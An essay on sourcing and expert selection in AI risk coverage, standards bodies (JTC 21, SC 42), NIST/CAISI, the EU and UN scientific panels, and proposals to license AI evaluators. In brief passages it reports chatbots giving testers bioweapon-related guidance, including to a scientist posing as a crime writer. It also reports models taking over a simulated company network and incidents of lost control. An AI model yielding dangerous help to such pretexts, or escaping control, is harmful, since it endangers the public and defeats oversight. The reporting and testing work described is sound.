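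The tone varied much more with who was speaking. Vicsek and colleagues counted sources as invested if they were developing or selling the AI product under discussion, even if they did so at a university.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
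| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story influences both its sources and its tone, so this finding does not prove that adding an independent source makes an article more critical. A short item about a new product may cite only the manufacturer, while an article about biased hiring software will cite the people it harmed. Reporters could also be critical without an independent source. At The New York Times, 38% of the articles that cited only invested people still emphasised costs, often because the journalist objected in their own voice. At The Wall Street Journal the figure was 7%.

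The studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the British and New York Times studies counted sources, whereas Vicsek and colleagues counted articles. Of the articles they studied, 75% included someone from a company and 64% included an expert or programmer from outside any company. Company sources can therefore be very common without determining the tone of most coverage, provided that other people appear beside them or the reporter challenges them. The difference between 33% in 2018 and 67% in 2024 does not show that industry's share doubled, because the two studies covered different countries, outlets and periods.

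None of these counts covers 2025 or 2026, and none is specifically about AI risk. In the American sample, only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues also reviewed studies of coverage after ChatGPT's launch. Those studies had conflicting findings on whether the coverage came to express more worry, and they mostly analysed only headlines or parts of articles. The 67% is best quoted as a figure for one newspaper in early 2024, before most of the events that now dominate the subject.

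### What "expert", "outside expert" and "critic" tell a reader

When a journalist calls someone an "AI expert", readers learn that the journalist thinks the person knows about AI, but not which part. Barakat found that The New York Times used the phrase for people in the technology industry, while one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Barakat thinks this wording implies that the real experts are inside the companies, and adds that the newspaper tended to present people from outside as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had said.

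The reporter may have meant only that the professor had no part in the work under discussion, which is how journalists often use "outside" and is a point in the professor's favour. Readers can't tell which meaning the reporter intended. "A computer scientist who was not involved in the test" is slightly longer but avoids the ambiguity.

"Critic" shows which side someone is on but not what they know. If a statistician has found a mistake in a company's test, calling the statistician a critic makes the finding sound like an attitude. "Sceptic" is worse, because it has two nearly opposite meanings in this subject. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose use it for Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, who think language models have serious flaws. Elsewhere it describes people who doubt that AI is dangerous.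 Someone could easily be sceptical about the technology and alarmed about the companies selling it.

An accurate label can also mislead. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as "the trained biologist" who runs Anthropic. He is, but his current job better indicates what he has seen and what he stands to gain. The most useful description of a source states their work on the question and any tie that might affect their answer.

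### When balance misleads

Reporters often try to be fair by quoting someone from each side, but this can mislead readers. For years, many newspapers covering climate change paired a scientist who accepted that people were warming the planet with one of the few who denied it. Readers could reasonably have concluded that scientists were evenly split.

Journalists can make a similar mistake on narrower questions about AI. AISI has repeatedly watched models take over a simulated company network, so quoting someone who says they can't would not make an article on that question more balanced. Whether the same models could take over a defended hospital network is still open, so a security practitioner who doubts it belongs in a story about that.

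Pairing works badly in a different way for extinction, because opinions are spread along a scale. An article that set Geoffrey Hinton's rough estimate of a 10% chance within ten years against Yann LeCun's "zero concerns" would make Hinton look like one extreme. But more than half of the researchers in the survey Alexander cited gave a figure at least as high, so Hinton may be closer to the middle than LeCun. The comparison is rough, since that survey question had no ten-year limit and another survey had a lower median. Still, the article would leave out the many researchers with intermediate views and those who think catastrophe is likely.

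Aiming for the middle has the same weakness, because the middle depends on which extremes a reporter chooses. Newton and Roose place themselves between sceptics, who doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to spread AI as fast as possible. Safety researchers who expect superintelligence and fear it belong to neither camp. The two hosts say they will take warnings from laboratory employees seriously, but that they have resisted being "doomer journalists" because coverage that leaves room only for panic can make people feel hopeless. That is a good reason to tell readers what they can do, but it doesn't help them judge how large the danger is.

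Leaving out a minority view can mislead readers as much as exaggerating it. An article about a bridge should include the one engineer who inspected a cracked joint, even if nineteen others think the bridge is safe. A minority view deserves more space when its holders have evidence the majority lacks, or when wrongly dismissing it would do great harm, and less space when its holders have only repeated one another.

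When reporters reuse the same sources, a minority view is much more likely to disappear from coverage as a whole, even if no reporter meant to exclude it. If 20% of a field dissents and a reporter picks two of its members at random, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither is a dissenter. If ten reporters each pick two people independently, the chance that none of them picks a dissenter is only about 1%, but if all ten quote the same two people, it is 64% again.

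### The April 2026 investigation

The New York Times based its investigation on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed making and using biological weapons. The scientists who supplied them were among a small group AI companies had enlisted to test their products. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described a frightening exchange from a test an AI company had hired him to run, but a confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot. A scientist in the Midwest, who requested anonymity for fear of professional reprisal, had obtained 8,000 words of instructions from a Google research tool.

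These people knew far more than most users about what to ask, and they chose which conversations to share. Esvelt, who had warned about synthetic biology for years, sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist to get answers. The transcripts are therefore good evidence that public models sometimes gave such answers, but they do not show how often. The newspaper reported some refusals but did not give a rate.

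To check its suppliers' claims about the danger, the newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The article doesn't say how many of the seven were worried, or whether any of them thought the conversations harmless.

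Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that the information was already public. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. The companies had an obvious interest in saying this. However, the Midwestern scientist also admitted that the instructions were not entirely accurate, while maintaining that they could have helped someone significantly.

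Other scientists were more doubtful about the danger from beginners than from experts. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together, but he was concerned about experienced people using AI. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, stressed the benefits to medicine. Unnamed "sceptics" made the general case against alarm, which was that chatbots repeat public information and that making a virus takes years of practice. The article would have been more informative had it quoted a named scientist with no company ties who had read the transcripts and thought the danger small, if such a person existed.

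The transcripts, like a virology test, show what a model can write, so they can't settle whether it provides uplift, meaning help beyond what people could get without it. Nobody reported giving the same questions to someone with only a search engine. The article mentioned research that found chatbots gave novices little help with the full range of work needed to make a virus, and said that AI companies had backed one of the studies. It did not say who made the virology test it cited, although the test's makers also have a stake in the scores.

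The sourcing was careful in other respects. The newspaper withheld dangerous details, disclosed Esvelt's consulting work and its own lawsuit against OpenAI, and reported that most experts still considered a major catastrophe unlikely. It also reported that dozens of experts thought AI was one of several technologies that had meaningfully raised the risk, which can be true even if a catastrophe remains unlikely.

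Some retellings kept that qualification, while others made the claim stronger. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* repeated that a major attack remained unlikely. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) described the chatbots' output as "actionable", which the companies disputed. A reporter who finds an expert's warning in a summary like this should check the original article, and preferably ask the expert.

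### Who pays for AI journalism

In late 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News about an article on the company's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the company objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and pays for them to work in newsrooms, had provided the money. One of its donors was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and was mentioned in the article. NBC then added a disclosure.

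Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, said it played no part in decisions about coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said the fellows worked under those newsrooms' editors. Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but suggested that editors should think carefully before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Tani's employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow but published none of their work.

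OpenAI's complaint is a good argument for disclosure, but it gives little reason to distrust the article, since the company apparently did not dispute its content. The donor in question also gave only a small share of the money. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of it and the Future of Life Institute about 1%. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Josh Hawley's witnesses in September 2026, gave $10,000, so a fellow who quotes him should probably mention the donation.

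Donors can influence what gets covered even when newsrooms keep their editorial independence. Tarbell told donors on its Manifund fundraising page that it wanted every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who understand the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accepted that fellows' stories are fact-checked like any others, but argued that the money amplifies their coverage. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training before nine months in a newsroom, and that training could also influence whom fellows think to call.

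Tarbell's role is growing. In October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, the podcast that Newton and Roose make with the American public broadcaster NPR, and another $250,000 went to an NPR reporting desk (Editor and Publisher, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). For their second episode, the hosts interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. Almost any technology journalist would have wanted that interview, but listeners should know that funders worried about AI risk helped to pay for it.

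AI companies fund journalism too. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million for AI fellowships in local newsrooms, half of it in credits for its own products (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). It had also renewed a $5 million deal to support local news (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) describes Axios' own three-year deal with OpenAI, for an undisclosed sum, and quotes Jim VandeHei of Axios as saying that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI".

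Much of OpenAI's money pays for newsrooms to use AI, whereas Tarbell's pays for reporting about it. This puts Tarbell's donors closer to the coverage, but OpenAI is a subject of that coverage, and a newsroom that builds its work around the company's products may find it hard to stop using them. The Pulitzer Center, which also funds reporting through grants, accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and promoting stories about extinction. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces up to $25,000 each for nine journalists to investigate AI's present effects, so the Center is also paying for coverage of the subjects it thinks matter most.

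A fair test of donors' influence would compare the sources that donor-funded reporters quote with those their colleagues quote on similar stories. Until someone does that, newsrooms can at least name the funder in the article and add a sentence disclosing the connection when the funder, or anyone it pays, appears in the story.

### Sourcing one story

Suppose a company announces that its new model has outscored virologists on a written test and warns that the model could help people make biological weapons, and a reporter has seven hours to file a story.

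1. Draft the headline first and list what would have to be true. "AI can teach anyone to make a virus" needs evidence about beginners, which a written test doesn't supply. "AI beats virologists on a test" needs much less.
2. Ask the company for the person who ran the test, and for the conditions. These include which questions the model answered, how many attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on.
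3. Find two people whom the company did not suggest. One should be a practising virologist who can judge the model's answers, and the other should have watched novices use a model in a laboratory. The author lists of published trials are a better place to look than last week's articles.
4. Send both of them the results before asking for a comment, and ask about jobs, shares, grants and access to models. If there is time for only two of the questions that an aide would put to a witness, ask which parts they have worked on themselves and who disagrees with them.
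5. Ring the person they name. If that person represents a small minority, say so, and explain what evidence they have. If a survey shows how opinion is spread, give the figures instead of relying on two quotes to represent everyone.
6. Describe each source by their work and their ties. "A virologist who reviewed the answers and has no links to the company" tells readers more than "an outside expert".
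7. Put specific criticisms to the company and leave it time to answer. Then check the headline against what the sources actually said, since none of them will have seen it.
8. Keep a list of everyone approached, including those who declined. If several refused because of confidentiality agreements, readers should know that too.

If the reporter has time for only one outside call, they should phone the person who has watched novices at work. The company already knows how its model did on the test, but it probably knows much less about what a beginner could do with the answers.

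## How standards bodies and official panels choose experts

People who write technical standards or sit on official panels usually stay for years, and companies and regulators act on what they write. A poor choice of expert is therefore harder to correct than in journalism, where a reporter can pick a better one for the next article.

Official bodies choose experts in two main ways. Standards committees let organisations send people, who negotiate until no serious objections remain, which they call consensus. Anyone whose employer will pay for the time can take part, so committees tend to contain the kinds of specialist that companies employ. Governments and international organisations choose the members of scientific panels individually, and the mix of disciplines depends on their criteria and quotas.

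### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to reduce risks to people's health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't define that level. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards. Once the Commission approves a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the law.

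People join JTC 21 through a national standards body, usually after their employer pays a membership fee, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) explains. Much of the drafting happens in working groups, where members represent themselves and their employers. The EU also pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but only national delegations can vote.

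A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told the Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Like the guru's followers in Goldman's example, these people added little evidence to one another's views.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else takes part. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee:

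| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory's main finding is that industry makes up 55% of the committee, but this figure combines companies and consultancies. Consultants don't have to name their clients, so outsiders can't tell how many of them represent industry. The sample is also incomplete, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts JTC 21's membership at more than 300. The Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions their membership online, but consultants looking for clients probably have more reason to do so than civil servants.

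The European Commission told the Observatory in January 2025 that industry was still the majority in JTC 21. A year later, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both counts could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Counting all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample as non-industry would put 62% of its members outside industry. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't check who answered or what "independent" meant.

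Headcounts also show little about who does the work. An official on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but could still influence a meeting by choosing when to ask a question or how strongly to object.

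### How an international definition of risk reached Europe

JTC 21 drew partly on existing international work. ISO and IEC, which set standards worldwide, have their own AI committee, SC 42, which people also join through national bodies. In Luxembourg, for example, members of the national AI commission get access to both committees, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). European standards bodies normally give priority to international standards, and when the Observatory investigated, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC ones.

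No recent public count of SC 42's members exists, but the Observatory's sources said nearly all of them came from large technology companies. A Huawei vice-president chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The consumer and trade union organisations that have a place in JTC 21 don't automatically get one in SC 42.

One of SC 42's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. It treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the Observatory that using the international definition of risk in Europe would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it for use in regulation. The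 dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed JTC 21's work on quality management by more than a year, and the Commission eventually judged the standard unsuitable for the AI Act.

Unlike the headcount, this case shows that membership can affect what a standard contains. SC 42's members may not have been protecting their employers, since managers ordinarily use "risk" in this sense. But a committee whose members all use a word the same way is unlikely to notice that it means something else in law.

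### Do the companies have to be in the room?

The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with expertise the committee needs.

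Engineers who build AI systems can help make a standard workable. A test they can't run is useless, and they will probably notice the problem first. Their practical knowledge is a much weaker reason to let companies decide how much bias or danger is acceptable, because a strict limit would cost the engineers' employers money. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and its system could still do harm.

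ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people outside the national standards bodies can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. By then, though, the committee has usually made its main choices. Taking part earlier takes time and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) reports that most of the experts it consulted considered the barriers to meaningful participation by civil society prohibitive, partly because of the time required. ETUC, which represents trade unions, gets an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including AI.

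Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, similarly argue that Europe's process for setting technical standards lacks public scrutiny (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). In November 2026, the European Ombudsman partly agreed, clearing the Commission of maladministration but urging it to press standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Publishing each member's employer and each consultant's clients would be a good start, because the committee would lose no expertise.

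### NIST and the appointment of Paul Christiano

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency with its own scientists, can also bring in experts by hiring them. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees had threatened to resign over plans to hire Paul Christiano at NIST's new AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly chosen Christiano, an alignment researcher with ties to effective altruism. Staff feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity.

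VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources. It described them as having direct knowledge but did not say they worked at NIST, so its report is weak evidence of how many staff objected.

The Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment in April anyway. According to its statement, reposted as *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, he had led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, and had pioneered a widely used method of training them on people's feedback. He had also started the model-testing project that became part of METR. He was plainly an expert on alignment, but Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists went further, telling VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The department's summary of his career mentioned no work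 on weapons, so he would have needed colleagues from other fields to cover them.

Kaushik also sympathised with the staff. NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and the new institute was supposed to test for dangers that were still hypothetical. Objecting to Christiano's associates was a poor way to raise that concern, because it did not address his competence. The staff would have done better to ask whether measurement scientists would have enough say in how the institute designed its tests.

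In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the centre to develop voluntary standards with industry and to test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That work needs security practitioners and biologists as well as people like Christiano.

### Two panels, two sets of quotas

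Official panels can include experts whose attendance no company will pay for. The EU and the United Nations (UN) both appointed scientific panels on AI in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the EU panel, and the UN's *FAQ* summarises those for the UN panel.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, the maximum | 40 |
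| Who appoints them | The European Commission | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Nationality | One to three from each European country with suitable applicants; at least four-fifths European overall | At most two of any nationality |
| Employees of AI companies | Barred | Allowed, but must disclose their interests |
| Main task | Advise regulators and alert them to risks | Write an annual scientific report |

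"European" in the table means from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

### The EU's sixty experts

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. The regulation itself doesn't require a doctorate. A virologist who had never worked on AI would fail the second condition, and a security practitioner who breaks into networks for clients but publishes nothing might fail it too. The call therefore favours people who study AI's dangers over people who know the field where the harm would occur, although the best candidates have both kinds of expertise.

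Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, two of which were about cybersecurity. One area combined biological weapons with manipulation, discrimination, loss of control and other subjects. No area had its own quota, but the regulation lets the Commission relax the national quotas if they would leave a gap in expertise.

The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. The members listed on its *AI Scientific Panel* page include Yoshua Bengio; Marius Hobbhahn, who testified at Josh Hawley's hearing; and Kamilė Lukošiūtė, who co-wrote the paper on what cyber tests leave out. Forty-nine of the sixty members are European, one more than the minimum. They come from 29 of the 30 eligible countries, all except Liechtenstein, and seven countries have reached the limit of three members each.

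These quotas make it harder to dismiss the panel as the voice of a few large countries. National authorities, which can ask the panel for help, are also more likely to find a member who knows their language and laws. But an excellent fourth German candidate can lose a place to someone less qualified from a country with no member. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how often that happened, because it doesn't have to publish the names of the people it turned down. Places were especially scarce for people from outside Europe, who could fill only twelve. At least two of those went to biosecurity specialists, Cassidy Nelson of Australia and Jassi Pannu of Canada.

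Nationality is also a poor guide to whether members think independently. The University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel* names five panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who belong or used to belong to one research centre in Cambridge. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so they count towards five national quotas, although the centre is outside the EU. Ten panel members belong to the European research network ELLIS (2026). Colleagues can disagree, but a quota for institutions would have done more to prevent shared mistakes.

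The independence rule bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. It doesn't bar people who used to work at an AI laboratory, and it doesn't clearly cover contracts held by a member's employer. Members must disclose relevant jobs and research funding from the past five years, including money that went to their research organisation.

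Such rules usually leave only people who have not seen the evidence, a problem the EU has partly solved. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can, with the support of a third of the panel, ask the Commission to demand information from a company that makes general-purpose models. The Commission can refuse, for example because of security risks. The panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a risk if a majority of members agree. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models.

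Companies are represented in a separate Advisory Forum. The Commission appointed its 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). This keeps scientific advice apart from the representation of interests more clearly than JTC 21 does.

### The UN's forty experts

Governments created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries and accepted about one in 65. The United States later objected, and the General Assembly appointed the members by a recorded vote in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

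The UN says its panel is interdisciplinary, and the short biographies on its *Panel Members* page allow a rough check. The count below puts members under computing unless their biography gives a professorship, former profession or main subject outside technical computing. People with joint posts, such as in computer science and linguistics, count as computing.

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 32 |
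| Physics | 2 |
| AI governance | 1 |
| Children's rights | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |

Computing accounts for 80% of the panel. A rule that also counted current work in AI could raise that to 88%, because the physician, the economist and the governance specialist all now work for AI organisations or in AI jobs. Many of the computer scientists also study AI's effects on society. Only one biography mentions cybersecurity, and none mentions virology or biosecurity. The biographies are only a few lines long, so some members may know more about these subjects than their biographies show. Still, if a laboratory told the panel that its model could help someone grow a virus, the panel would probably need to consult outside experts to judge the claim, which its rules allow it to do informally.

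The quotas worked as intended, giving the panel 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Uganda and Cabo Verde. Its members may notice problems that a panel of only Americans and Europeans would miss, such as a safety test that works only in English. The nationality limit can't explain the lack of biologists, since many of the 37 countries have virologists. A more likely reason is that the UN balanced countries and genders much more carefully than disciplines. It could have reserved two seats each for biology, cybersecurity and law without dropping any country.

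Limiting each nationality to two members also does little to limit how many come from companies. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four members work mainly for large American technology firms. Their biographies list Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and none of the four members is American. The EU's rules would exclude all of them. They give the UN panel some direct knowledge of the industry, but readers of its reports should check what these members have disclosed.

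Bengio is the only person on both panels, so agreement between them would be some evidence for their conclusion. It would be stronger evidence if they were not mostly reading the same research.

### Why competence isn't enough

Sheila Jasanoff's point that an advisory body must itself answer to the public helps explain why officials use quotas and public declarations instead of simply appointing the sixty most able applicants. A panel can have sound data and honest members and still lose the public's trust if nobody knows why those members were chosen. This matters most when the evidence is insufficient and the panel has to use its judgement, as it often will with AI.

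JTC 21's main weakness is its lack of public accountability. Its members may well be competent, but the public can't find out who they are or what they argued about. The UN panel is much more open about its membership, but weaker on knowledge of biological and cyber risks. Legitimacy can't make up for that, because a panel that every government accepts could still misjudge the danger from a virus.

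Governments disagree about how much control they need before they will accept a panel's findings. Oweke compares the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help to choose the questions and approve the summaries. Those reports take six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI panel reports annually, and neither governments nor the UN approve its findings. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted the panel to be more closely linked to governments, but richer countries opposed this.

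Officials who helped to frame a report are less likely to ignore it, but they may also soften the parts they dislike. The panel's independence seems worth keeping, given how quickly AI changes, but it makes the selection of members more important because nobody else can correct the panel before it publishes. Governments left the members to write most of their own procedures, and Oweke doubts that this will be easy for forty people who mostly meet online. Adding outside reviewers in virology and security, and publishing their comments, would make up for some of the expertise that the selection missed.

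### Should evaluators need a licence?

US lawmakers are considering a different way to certify some experts on AI risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill would set up a licensing system for the outside organisations that check AI companies. An earlier draft would have had CAISI's director issue the licences, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed organisation and give it sufficient access to company materials.

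In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It also required outside evaluation, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. They could certify themselves, which Hashim (2026) criticized in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and the department could never set standards for them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

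Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This seems likely, since a company that can choose its evaluator has little reason to hire the strictest one, and the ban on paying for a result doesn't stop it from hiring someone else next year. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

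Competition between evaluators isn't necessarily bad. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that competition between licensed firms could attract former laboratory engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes, and that each firm would build a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Anthropic's draft also had evaluators compete, but without requiring a licence.

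The best reason to hesitate before licensing evaluators is that nobody yet agrees on what they should know. Safety researchers often disagreed about which research proposals were better, so an exam on questions like that would mainly test whether candidates shared the examiners' opinions. A licence could also protect the first firms to get one, and if former laboratory staff wrote the requirements, people with other backgrounds might struggle to qualify.

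A licence would not remove the conflict of interest if companies still chose and paid their evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit-rating agencies had official recognition, but the issuers of securities paid them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning an evaluator to each company and collecting the fee itself.

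These are reasons to design a licence carefully and keep it narrow. An examiner can check some skills without settling any of the larger disputes. The licence could require a firm that tests for cyber risk to find planted flaws in a practice network, and a firm that tests for biological risk to show that people with laboratory experience design and mark its tests. Every firm should be able to keep dangerous findings secret and state the conditions of each test. The licence should list the risks it covers and expire after a year or two, because a firm that tested one generation of models well may not do so with the next.
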